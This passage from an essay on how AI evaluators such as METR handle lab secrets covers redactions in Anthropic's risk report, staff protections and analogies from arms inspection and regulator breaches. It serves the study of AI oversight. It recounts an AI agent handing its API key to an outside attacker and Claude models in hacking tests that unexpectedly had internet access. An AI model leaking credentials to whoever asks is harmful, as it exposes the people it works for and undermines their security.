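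Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

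This is a strong argument for withholding a method. If one change in training had doubled the efficiency of Anthropic's research, rivals that learned of it would know what to try next. The argument is weaker for withholding evidence about how much staff rely on AI or whether a shortage of data is likely, although even a hint that a problem is solvable can encourage a competitor to keep working on it. Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock-market flotation ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Because the same cuts serve both safety and profit, outsiders cannot tell which passages the company would have removed if it were not planning to sell shares.

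McCandlish also stressed that this work had begun well before the scheme for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The terms were indeed broader than those Anthropic announced in October:

| Arrangement | What the lab may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier | Anything, because it must approve the report | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's third tier | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Whether each redaction was justified |
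| METR's November assessment | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| OpenAI's stated practice | Confidential information | Whether OpenAI made major redactions |

The narrower terms might not have saved much of the evidence, because METR had relied heavily on data about training and computing power, which Anthropic gives as examples of commercially sensitive information. The clearest gain would have been METR's right to say which redactions it considered unjustified.

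### The public and private versions

METR was able to tell readers something important about the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which they had never seen. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

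The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But it omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold, and probably left readers less worried than the company's own analysts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR judged that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

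None of this required METR to publish a trade secret. An evaluator who can read both the full and public versions can say when the public one is misleading, which its readers would not suspect. That is a good reason to protect the evaluator's freedom to state conclusions, even where the lab has a strong claim to keep the underlying data confidential.

Publishing conclusions alone may still not be enough. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or reject. Accountants can sign a one-page opinion because they broadly agree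 on how to count money. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so another expert who sees only their opinion cannot tell whether their method was sound.

### A full copy for a government body

One way to get a second opinion is to give the unredacted report to officials who can keep it secret. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi, who wanted fewer redactions but preferred a censored report to none, supports the idea. A congressional committee could demand the full report and question the company about it. The European Commission could try to obtain the report through a formal request for information under the AI Act.

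Requiring every evaluator to send its full report to the same office on the day of publication would work better than occasional demands for reports. Officials would not need to know what to ask for, and the lab could not choose which reports they saw. Officials could compare the full report with the public version, judge whether the redactions had changed the overall impression, and act on a danger that the evaluator could not describe publicly.

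Each extra copy of the report could be stolen, though officials could reduce this risk by reading it on the lab's own machines. Officials might also misuse the report. If it explained how one company doubled its speed, a government might use it to speed up its own AI programme or help a favoured firm. A government that shared the lab's preference for secrecy would also add little accountability. The Trump administration has withheld key documents about how it tests models.

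Even a diligent and honest office would not resolve Cotra's objection. The public would have two institutions' judgements instead of one, but independent researchers still could not examine the evidence.

### A neutral judge of redactions

A person with no stake in the dispute could decide each contested redaction. American courts already do something similar under the Freedom of Information Act. When an agency refuses to release a document, a judge may read it in private and decide whether one of the law's exemptions applies. The agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt part.

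For AI reports, the lab would mark each passage it wanted to remove and name the agreed category it fell into. If the evaluator contested a cut, the judge would read the passage and assess how much it would help a rival or an attacker, and how much readers would lose without it. Reviewing 40 disputed passages at an hour each would take about one working week, so the process need not delay a report for long.

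The judge could also propose a less precise wording. Suppose an evaluator's report stated that a lab had made its training 3.4 times as efficient in a year by changing one named method. The judge might remove the method and replace the figure with "between two and five times". Rivals would learn much less about how to copy the improvement, but readers would still know it was large. A lab that can redact on its own authority has little reason to look for such compromises.

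The judge would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a trade secret, and most people who have it work for a lab, used to, or might want to. Someone who handled disputes for several labs would also learn many of their most valuable ideas. A panel that excluded anyone with recent ties to the lab involved would reduce conflicts of interest, but more people would then know the secrets.

A lab and an evaluator could write this procedure into their contract today, as companies do with arbitration. The lab has little incentive to agree, because it would give up a power it now holds alone, but a government could require it. According to CNBC (2026), California's governor signed two bills in September, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a model in which the government licenses verification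 organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act in Congress also contains a provision for them. If a licence came with standard rules on publication and disputed redactions, a small evaluator would no longer have to negotiate those rules with a company that has thousands of employees.

### Staff who talk to overseers

An evaluator's right to publish is of little use if employees are afraid to tell the evaluator anything. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", a spokesperson told CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

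OpenAI disputed this. It said that it was committed to embedding external assessors, that close work with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work, and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may raise a genuine safety concern with an evaluator and, while doing so, share a file the evaluator wasn't permitted to see. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders cannot judge whether the employees broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule as a pretext. In either case, the dismissals could discourage other staff. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties. He is in a dispute with OpenAI and was describing other people's fears, but such fears would be understandable after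 three dismissals whose exact grounds outsiders cannot check.

Existing law gives staff only partial protection. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research, so an employee with a well-founded fear of catastrophe has much less legal protection when answering an on-site evaluator's questions than when reporting to the state.

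Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list, or a lab could promise in its contracts with staff and evaluators not to punish such conversations. Either protection would need limits, because an employee selling secrets could otherwise claim to have been helping with oversight. It could be limited to conversations with named overseers, on subjects within the agreed assessment, using systems secured by the lab. It should not depend on anyone telling the company first. Apollo Research's team has to tell OpenAI first when unlisted staff approach it.

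A lab could still fire someone for talking and give another reason. To prove the real reason, the employee would need a court or regulator that could order the lab to hand over its internal messages about the dismissal.

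## Arms inspectors as a route for espionage

Confidentiality agreements control what an honest overseer tells the public, but they do little against one who also works for an intelligence service. Governments fear this kind of spying when they let foreign inspectors into weapons plants and military bases, and in Iraq in the 1990s the fear was partly justified.

### How UN inspectors came to rely on spies

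In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. Formally, inspectors could enter any site, read any document and question anyone they judged necessary.

Iraq did not intend to show the inspectors everything, and UNSCOM had no intelligence section of its own. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), the UN asked its members for help in 1992. The US Air Force lent a U-2 spy plane and its crew, and the US government supplied satellite photographs. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM from 1997, said that at least 40 other countries contributed. Several sent intelligence and weapons experts to serve on the inspection teams, and Russia's contingent included a senior KGB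 officer.

UNSCOM's deputy head was always an American. Charles Duelfer, who took the post in 1993 on secondment from the State Department, describes himself in Sutterlin's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) as a link to the US government who could tell Rolf Ekeus, then the chairman, what messages from Washington really meant. By 1997 Iraq was complaining about the dominance of the "Anglo-Saxons", and Russia proposed a deputy for each of the Security Council's five permanent members, which would have given four more governments the same kind of link.

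Intelligence became more important to UNSCOM in 1995. Its inspectors had learned that Iraq had bought tons of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria and normally buy by the kilogram, and in July Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had directed much of Iraq's weapons work, defected to Jordan. He told the CIA that the organisations hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. Anyone who eavesdropped on them to find weapons would therefore also learn how Saddam was protected.

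UNSCOM decided to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications anyway. Scott Ritter, one of its leading inspectors, persuaded Israel's intelligence service to provide radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. British analysts worked through thousands of hours of recordings, 99% of which were useless. By the end of 1997 Butler feared that an Iraqi search would expose the inspectors, so American agencies built automatic listening devices. In March 1998 military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and hid the devices there. The devices sent their recordings by satellite to National Security Agency headquarters, so UNSCOM now depended on the Americans to tell it what the devices had picked up.

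### What the United States admitted

On 6 January 1999 two American newspapers, relying on sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reported that Washington had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration conceded it had installed equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. The administration reportedly gave Butler and Duelfer the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials argued that UN resolutions called for such help, and that Iraq was to blame because it had the same people guard the weapons and the regime.

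American officials told TIME that the recordings could help track Saddam Hussein's guards and identify possible bombing targets, but added little to what the United States already knew. Butler said he had never approved help to any country for its own purposes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Furor Expected Over Report on Iraq Inspectors* (1999). His denial is compatible with the American account, since he could have approved the eavesdropping solely to find weapons and Washington could still have used the rest of the recordings.

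A more serious report followed on 2 March. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. They allegedly hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that, unlike in the operation Washington had confirmed, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and the messages had nothing to do with its mandate.

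The evidence for this second operation is weaker. The report relied on unnamed officials and on documents, and Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing about the operation. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did had been in support of UNSCOM, but would not say whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed. He also denied that Washington had used intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM to bring about regime change, but his denial did not rule out using it to choose bombing targets. Ritter went further, writing that a team with nine CIA officers was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, but he did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

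Ekeus was more critical after he left. In 2002 he said that the United States had tried to steer inspections to serve its own interests and wanted to know where Saddam Hussein was hiding, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*. He did not think this was true of the first few years, and was unclear about which incidents had happened under him and which under Butler.

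### How UNSCOM ended

Iraq had already stopped the inspections when the newspaper reports of spying appeared. It banned inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring of known sites at the end of October. UNSCOM's staff left on 16 December, just before American and British planes began bombing. The spying reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and that December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

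Iraq's complaint was partly true, but Iraq was also hiding weapons programmes and spying on the inspectors. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* reports that Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad operations to get advance warning of inspections. Inspectors in a hostile country have to protect their own plans as well as their host's secrets.

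UNSCOM still achieved a great deal. A panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim reviewed its work in early 1999. Amorim's *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* credits UNSCOM with accounting for 817 of 819 imported missiles and overseeing or certifying the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The panel concluded that the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes was gone. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA and were partly judging their own organisations, although counts of destroyed missiles are harder to distort than general praise.

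### Repairs and their price

The panel proposed that inspectors take intelligence from governments but give none back, and UNMOVIC adopted this rule. Rice (2000), in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, adds that staff could ask an intelligence service to clarify a tip, but could neither seek nor receive instructions from any government. UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* notes that its staff, unlike UNSCOM's, were UN employees. They also had the status of international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take orders from their home countries.

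These rules address the loaned staff and the sharing of recordings, but they would not have exposed an antenna inside a camera relay. Amorim's panel also wanted inspectors to buy monitoring technology independently and analyse more samples themselves, which would leave fewer chances to tamper with equipment.

Even under a strict one-way rule, where inspectors receive tips but never report back, an intelligence service that supplies a tip can still learn where the host moves things by watching how it reacts to the inspection. American satellites sometimes saw Iraqis carrying banned items out of the back of a building as inspectors arrived at the front.

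Inspectors who are independent of governments may also receive less intelligence from them. The US Department of Defense briefing *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC* objected that the new body's design reduced American influence, and warned that this might discourage the United States from sharing some sensitive intelligence. Amorim's panel expected governments to share more with an organisation whose security they trusted. Security was still a concern decades later, when the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) listed among its lessons from past disarmament that security culture must improve to the standard of classified work.

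UNMOVIC inspected Iraq only from November 2002 to March 2003, which was too short a time to show whether its safeguards would have held.

### Managed access under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes rules meant to protect secrets without relying on inspectors to be trustworthy. If one member state suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected site might be a drug factory with valuable trade secrets. Under the convention's managed access rules, the host may cover sensitive items but must satisfy the inspectors by other means that it is complying.

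1. The requesting state names the site. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and needs a three-quarters majority to do so.
2. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, it has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. The host takes the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival and lets it inside within 108 hours. Meanwhile, the two sides negotiate what the team will see.
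4. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether substances relevant to the treaty are present, so that a sample does not reveal the recipe for a drug. It may also have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings, or admit only one inspector to a room.
5. If the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the item has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
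6. The team has up to 84 hours at the site unless the host agrees to more. Its report covers relevant facts and how much access and cooperation it received.

The host cannot use a trade secret to claim a complete exemption, because the inspectors would report a refusal to offer any alternative. But each concession weakens the inspection. If one of 20 buildings contains an illegal reactor and the inspectors pick five at random, they have a 75% chance of missing it. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious buildings. The delay could also give a host about five days to clean up, and inspectors who record departing vehicles would still not know what workers poured down a drain.

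By 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, so this kind of managed access had been tested in exercises but never in a real dispute. The Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, also allows managed access.

### Who may enter and what they may carry

Under the convention's confidentiality annex, the OPCW may request only the minimum information it needs, and a state can mark its own information as confidential. Staff see that information only if their work requires it, and they sign a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. The director-general can discipline staff who break the rules and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. A special commission handles disputes between a state and the organisation. However, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret could not expect compensation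 from it.

A host can refuse an inspector it distrusts without proving anything. The OPCW sends each state the names of proposed inspectors, and the state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to refuse any of them in writing. It can also object to an inspector later, but once it has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the director-general takes the matter to the executive council. Citizens of the host and of the state requesting a challenge inspection cannot serve on the team for that inspection.

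Inspectors may bring only approved equipment, and the host may examine it at the border in their presence. This examination could reveal an extra antenna more easily than any background check. It would work less well against a chip that looks just like a harmless one, or against a technician who changes the equipment during later maintenance. UNSCOM's relays needed regular maintenance, and at least two other technicians whom Washington lent to run the cameras reportedly worked for the CIA.

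### The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA has acknowledged at least one theft of its data. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts and demanded an inquiry into Israel's nuclear activities. The agency confirmed that the hackers had taken the details from an old server, which it had shut down some time before, and said it did not believe they had obtained sensitive inspection data.

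The IAEA also reported in May 2025 that Iran had obtained and analysed highly confidential agency documents several years earlier. Iran rejected the report. If the agency was right, Iran spied on its inspectors, as Iraq had spied on UNSCOM. A state that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare its answers or move the evidence.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The agency said they were about a third of its most experienced inspectors assigned to the country and included experts in uranium enrichment. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed the decision but condemned it as disproportionate. Iran presented the decision as a response to political pressure from the United States and three European countries, not to a leak. The agency could send other inspectors, but it could not quickly replace the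 lost experience of Iran's enrichment plants.

In June 2025, Iran accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of leaking information to Israel. Iranian media published what they said were captured Israeli documents proving that the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Iranian officials also claimed that an IAEA report had prepared the way for Israel's attack on 13 June. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that the decision to attack was political and had nothing to do with the agency's reports, and that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. After the war, Iran passed a law suspending its cooperation with the agency.

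No independent examiner has publicly authenticated the documents. Israel could also have learned at least some of the names elsewhere. A UN sanctions list from March 2007 named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi, whom Israel killed in June 2025. Their deaths are therefore poor evidence that the agency leaked information, though it may have done so.

### Telling a leak from an excuse

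A host can have a genuine complaint about spying and still use it to obstruct inspectors. An outsider can assess the alleged leak by checking whether anyone other than the accuser has confirmed it and whether the information could have come from elsewhere. Comparing the host's response with the alleged leak can help show whether the host is obstructing. Replacing a suspect inspector or device would suggest that it wants to fix the problem, whereas ending all inspections would suggest that it wants no inspections at all.

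| Case | Confirmation beyond the accuser | Other possible sources | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, eavesdropping on its security services | American officials conceded the main facts | Some, since Washington had other means of spying on Iraq | Iraq had already banned all inspections, including the IAEA's |
| IAEA server, 2012 | The agency confirmed the theft | None needed, since the hackers published the data | No host used it to stop inspections |
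| Iran, 2023 | Iran did not give a leak as its reason | Does not apply | Iran excluded experienced inspectors |
| Iran, 2025 | None made public | At least two scientists were on a public sanctions list | Iran suspended cooperation with the whole agency |

By this test, Iraq's complaint was largely justified, but its response was obstructive. The 2012 theft was a proven leak and involved no obstruction. Iran's action in 2023 was obstructive, although no leak had been alleged. The 2025 accusation remains unproven, but Iran had just been attacked and had more reason than usual to fear that information about its sites would reach an enemy.

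The test will sometimes be unfair to an honest accuser, because intelligence services rarely admit what they have done and the host may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its own agents. A neutral body that can examine secret evidence would help, as long as inspections continue during its review.

### What carries over to AI

Most published comparisons of arms control and AI concern agreements between states. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verification problems in AI could become no harder than those that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. The preparation would have to include affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing private information. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) discusses inspections of data centres, chip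 factories and AI developers, citing earlier inspection regimes as precedents.

Baker's conclusion applies especially to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, and is much less reassuring about training methods that a visitor can memorise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines security features in chips and separate monitoring devices with methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It warns that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. These studies mainly examine states checking one another, so they do not show that a company should have the right, as a state does, to reject a named inspector.

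Baker also recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with powers and precedents that would let states close its gaps quickly when they have the political will. SIPRI warns, however, that inspectors find it hard to recover rights they have given away. States could avoid this problem by granting inspectors broad rights, even if inspectors use only some of them at first. UNSCOM never used the full potential of its monitoring plan, and Amorim's panel found that the existing rights allowed much more intrusive inspections.

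## Leaks from regulators, auditors and AI evaluators

Few overseers have intelligence agents on their teams, as UNSCOM did. Civil regulators and auditors have mostly lost secrets through hacked email, vulnerable equipment and staff who took files with them. AI evaluators have a much shorter history, but their incidents in 2026 included a stolen access key, an exposed database and test systems left connected to the internet.

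### Break-ins at regulators

In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. It was reviewing the first Covid-19 vaccines at the time and held the manufacturers' confidential applications. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the hackers had accessed documents from their applications, according to *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021). The hackers used a staff member's account and got past its two-step login check. *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) reports that they were detected because they logged in at unusual times. The EMA found that the breach affected only one IT application.

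Accounts differ on how long the hackers had access to the EMA's systems. The agency's head told the European Parliament that the attack had lasted a couple of weeks, SecurityWeek reported. Three months later a Dutch newspaper, citing sources close to the investigation, blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies, according to Reuters (2021). According to Gizmodo's summary, the newspaper reported that the Chinese spies attacked through a German university in the first half of 2020 and that the Russians later had access for more than a month. The EMA had not said who was responsible.

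The breach of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) did not delay the COVID-19 vaccines, and the agency notified the companies whose documents the hackers had reached. In January 2021 the EMA confirmed that some of the stolen documents had appeared online, and it later said that someone had doctored them first. If someone stole and doctored an AI evaluator's report, the evaluator might have to publish the original, including the lab's secrets, to prove that the doctored version was false.

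The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises others on security, ran an online tool in which chemical plants reported their dangerous substances and how they guarded them. On 23 January 2024, an intruder got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to take emergency measures to protect the same product.

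The plants' files could have shown a terrorist where a plant kept its chemicals, what alarms and fences it had, and where its weaknesses were. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says the agency noticed the intruder on 26 January and took the system offline. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had got beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not expose the keys.

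CISA was slower to warn the people affected. Officials had acknowledged the breach to journalists in March, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*, but the agency's letter to the plants, CISA (2024), is dated 20 June. The agency had never collected addresses for the workers whose names it had checked for terrorist links, so it asked the plants to tell them.

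Congress had let the chemical security programme lapse in July 2023, six months before the break-in, so CISA still held the security plans of plants it no longer had the authority to inspect. It had some reason to keep them, since Congress might have revived the programme. An AI evaluator rarely has such a reason to keep a lab's files after an assessment, and deleting them prevents their theft in a later breach of the evaluator.

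The longest of these break-ins was at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. From May 2023 until early 2025, hackers used an administrator's account to access about 103 mailboxes and roughly 150,000 emails, according to a draft letter to Congress described in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). Microsoft noticed the unusual activity and warned the regulator on 11 February 2025, about 21 months after the hackers got in.

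The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. They may also have contained details of the banks' cyber defences and known weaknesses, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*. The OCC (2025) said in its first public notice that a limited number of accounts were affected and that there was no sign of any impact on the financial sector. Six weeks later it told Congress that the breach was a major incident. The acting head of the OCC (2025) admitted that "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" had contributed to it.

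In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said it had reset all the credentials for its Microsoft systems, tightened its oversight of the contractor that managed its email, and hired two security firms to investigate. JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Banking Dive adds that Bank of America reportedly did the same, while Citi kept sharing information electronically because, according to one source, it had not been sending classified information by email. The Paypers noted that the OCC had not yet told every affected bank what the hackers might have taken.

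The banks could change how they sent information, but the law still required them to answer their examiners. By contrast, an AI evaluator who works at a lab's invitation could lose access to that lab, and perhaps to others, after a single leak.

In March 2026 attackers broke into the cloud system that hosts the European Commission's public websites. The Commission did not detect them for five days, according to Security Affairs' *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says*. The attackers claimed to have taken 350 GB of data, but the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *European Commission confirms platform data breach*. A breach of a website host is weak evidence about the security of a system built for secret models. But the Commission, which includes the EU's AI Office, can now demand access to model weights, so labs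 can reasonably ask how the two systems differ.

### Leaks by staff

Charles Littlejohn worked for the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), through the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. He leaked Donald Trump's tax records to The New York Times, then those of thousands of the richest Americans to the news organisation ProPublica. He had permission to use the database, made his searches look routine and avoided the alarms for large downloads. He copied the first records in late 2018, and the newspaper published its articles in September 2020.

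Littlejohn pleaded guilty and received a five-year prison sentence in January 2024. The IRS eventually notified more than 400,000 taxpayers, most of them businesses, that he might have exposed their data. Two years after the sentence, the Treasury cancelled its contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton.

Littlejohn believed the public should know how little tax some rich people paid. Labs may worry about evaluators with similar motives, since many people choose this work because they think AI is dangerous. An evaluator who can publish conclusions freely and show the full evidence to officials has less reason to leak it. This would not stop everyone. Most of what he exposed was legal, so an official channel for reporting wrongdoing would not have given Littlejohn the publicity he wanted.

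In another American case, an overseer's own secrets leaked to a firm it oversaw. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of accounting firms' audits of listed companies, and the firms are not supposed to know in advance which audits it will pick. In 2015 a PCAOB employee took a job at the accounting firm KPMG and brought confidential inspection plans with him. A second employee later followed him to KPMG, and a third, who hoped for a job there, passed on lists of planned inspections while still working at the PCAOB.

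KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections. Some of its senior staff used the list to have colleagues go back over the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. This went on for nearly two years, until a KPMG partner received advance warning of an inspection and reported it in February 2017. KPMG told the authorities and dismissed several partners. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over the leak and over cheating in its internal training exams.

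The leak meant that the inspections no longer measured the quality of KPMG's ordinary work, though no client lost a trade secret. A lab could spoil an assessment in the same way if it learned which training transcripts an evaluator would sample or which employees the evaluator would interview. The evaluator could prevent much of this by drawing the sample at random on the day it starts reading, so that there is no list to leak beforehand.

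### METR's two incidents

METR has given the fullest account of security failures at an AI evaluator. In its disclosure of 31 August, METR (2026) divides its data into four categories:

1. Published data, such as evaluation results on its website.
2. Unpublished results and outputs from public models, and the keys that give access to those models.
3. Results and outputs from private models, hidden reasoning, and the keys to private models or versions without the usual safeguards.
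4. Highly sensitive information about labs, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

METR puts tight controls on the third and fourth categories, and makes the first two easier for its researchers to use.

In March 2026 a researcher with no access to the sensitive categories was running AI agents through an app on a personal cloud server. An AI tool had written much of the app's code, and a flaw in that code silently switched off the login check, so for several days anyone on the internet could use the app. An attacker found it, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites, and asked one of the agents for its API key. The agent supplied the key, which belonged to METR's account for public models.

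Over the next three weeks the attacker used the key for about $600,000 worth of model usage. METR lost no money, because the developer had given it the credits for free. The lack of a bill also helps explain why METR took so long to notice. At the time, there was no way to put a spending limit on the key. Staff were also used to high token usage and odd error messages, because METR's own evaluations often produced both. Not all staff could see on the internal dashboard which requests the developer had rejected for exceeding rate limits.

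Once METR realised that the usage did not come from an evaluation, it suspended the researcher's access, replaced the keys, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. It has since added spending alerts where it can, and it now requires a security review before researchers put an app online.

The second incident came closer to the labs' secrets. In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent staff fraudulent messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

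Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database behind the viewer was supposed to contain nothing above the second category, but someone had accidentally included some third-category outputs. METR took the faulty service offline after the warning, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

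The hackers had tried the same service in passing, but METR believes they did not discover the bug or read anything private. To reach the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, work out how to use it, and identify and download the right files without triggering any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely.

Outsiders cannot check this conclusion, because it depends on METR's own logs. METR investigated with the help of a security company, Calif, which also did its own assessment of the March theft. Several AI companies that work with METR saw the disclosure before publication, and their comments led to minor wording changes. METR has an interest in reassuring those companies, but it also volunteered details that make it look careless, such as restoring a faulty service.

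METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public apps off its internal systems, shut down old equipment and made its access keys expire sooner.

### METR's rules before the incidents

Weeks before the March theft, METR had published a description of its confidentiality rules, accurate as of 17 February. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to available only to particular teams. The names of documents and chat channels start with the level, so staff do not have to remember it. METR also uses codenames and limits who can read each model's transcripts.

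New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also gives them examples of easy mistakes, such as putting a secret in a meeting title that appears on a screen outside the room, or betting on a public prediction market, which could reveal inside knowledge. Staff should also avoid denying that METR has access to a model, even when the denial would be true. If they always deny access when METR doesn't have it, people will take silence to mean that it does. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one.

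These rules would have done little to prevent the March theft. METR restricts which programs can run on its own computers and requires approved devices for most services, but those controls did not cover the researcher's server. The separation of teams did limit the damage, because the researcher had no sensitive keys for the attacker to steal. That separation failed in May, when data from a restricted category was copied into a database meant for less sensitive material, where the permissions on the original files did not protect it.

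Codenames could have made the exposed outputs harder to interpret, at least if the files did not name the developer elsewhere. Apollo Research described a similar idea in an early policy, under which its own staff might see only "model 1" instead of the lab's name. Apollo Research also treats every new project as secret until someone argues for sharing it more widely. Unlike METR, it said it would not discuss its computer security in public. This gives attackers less to work with, but labs then have to ask privately how Apollo Research protects their information.

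### Test systems connected to the internet

An evaluation partner can also lose control of what a model does. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in systems built by the security company Irregular. Claude models had to break into fictional companies and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

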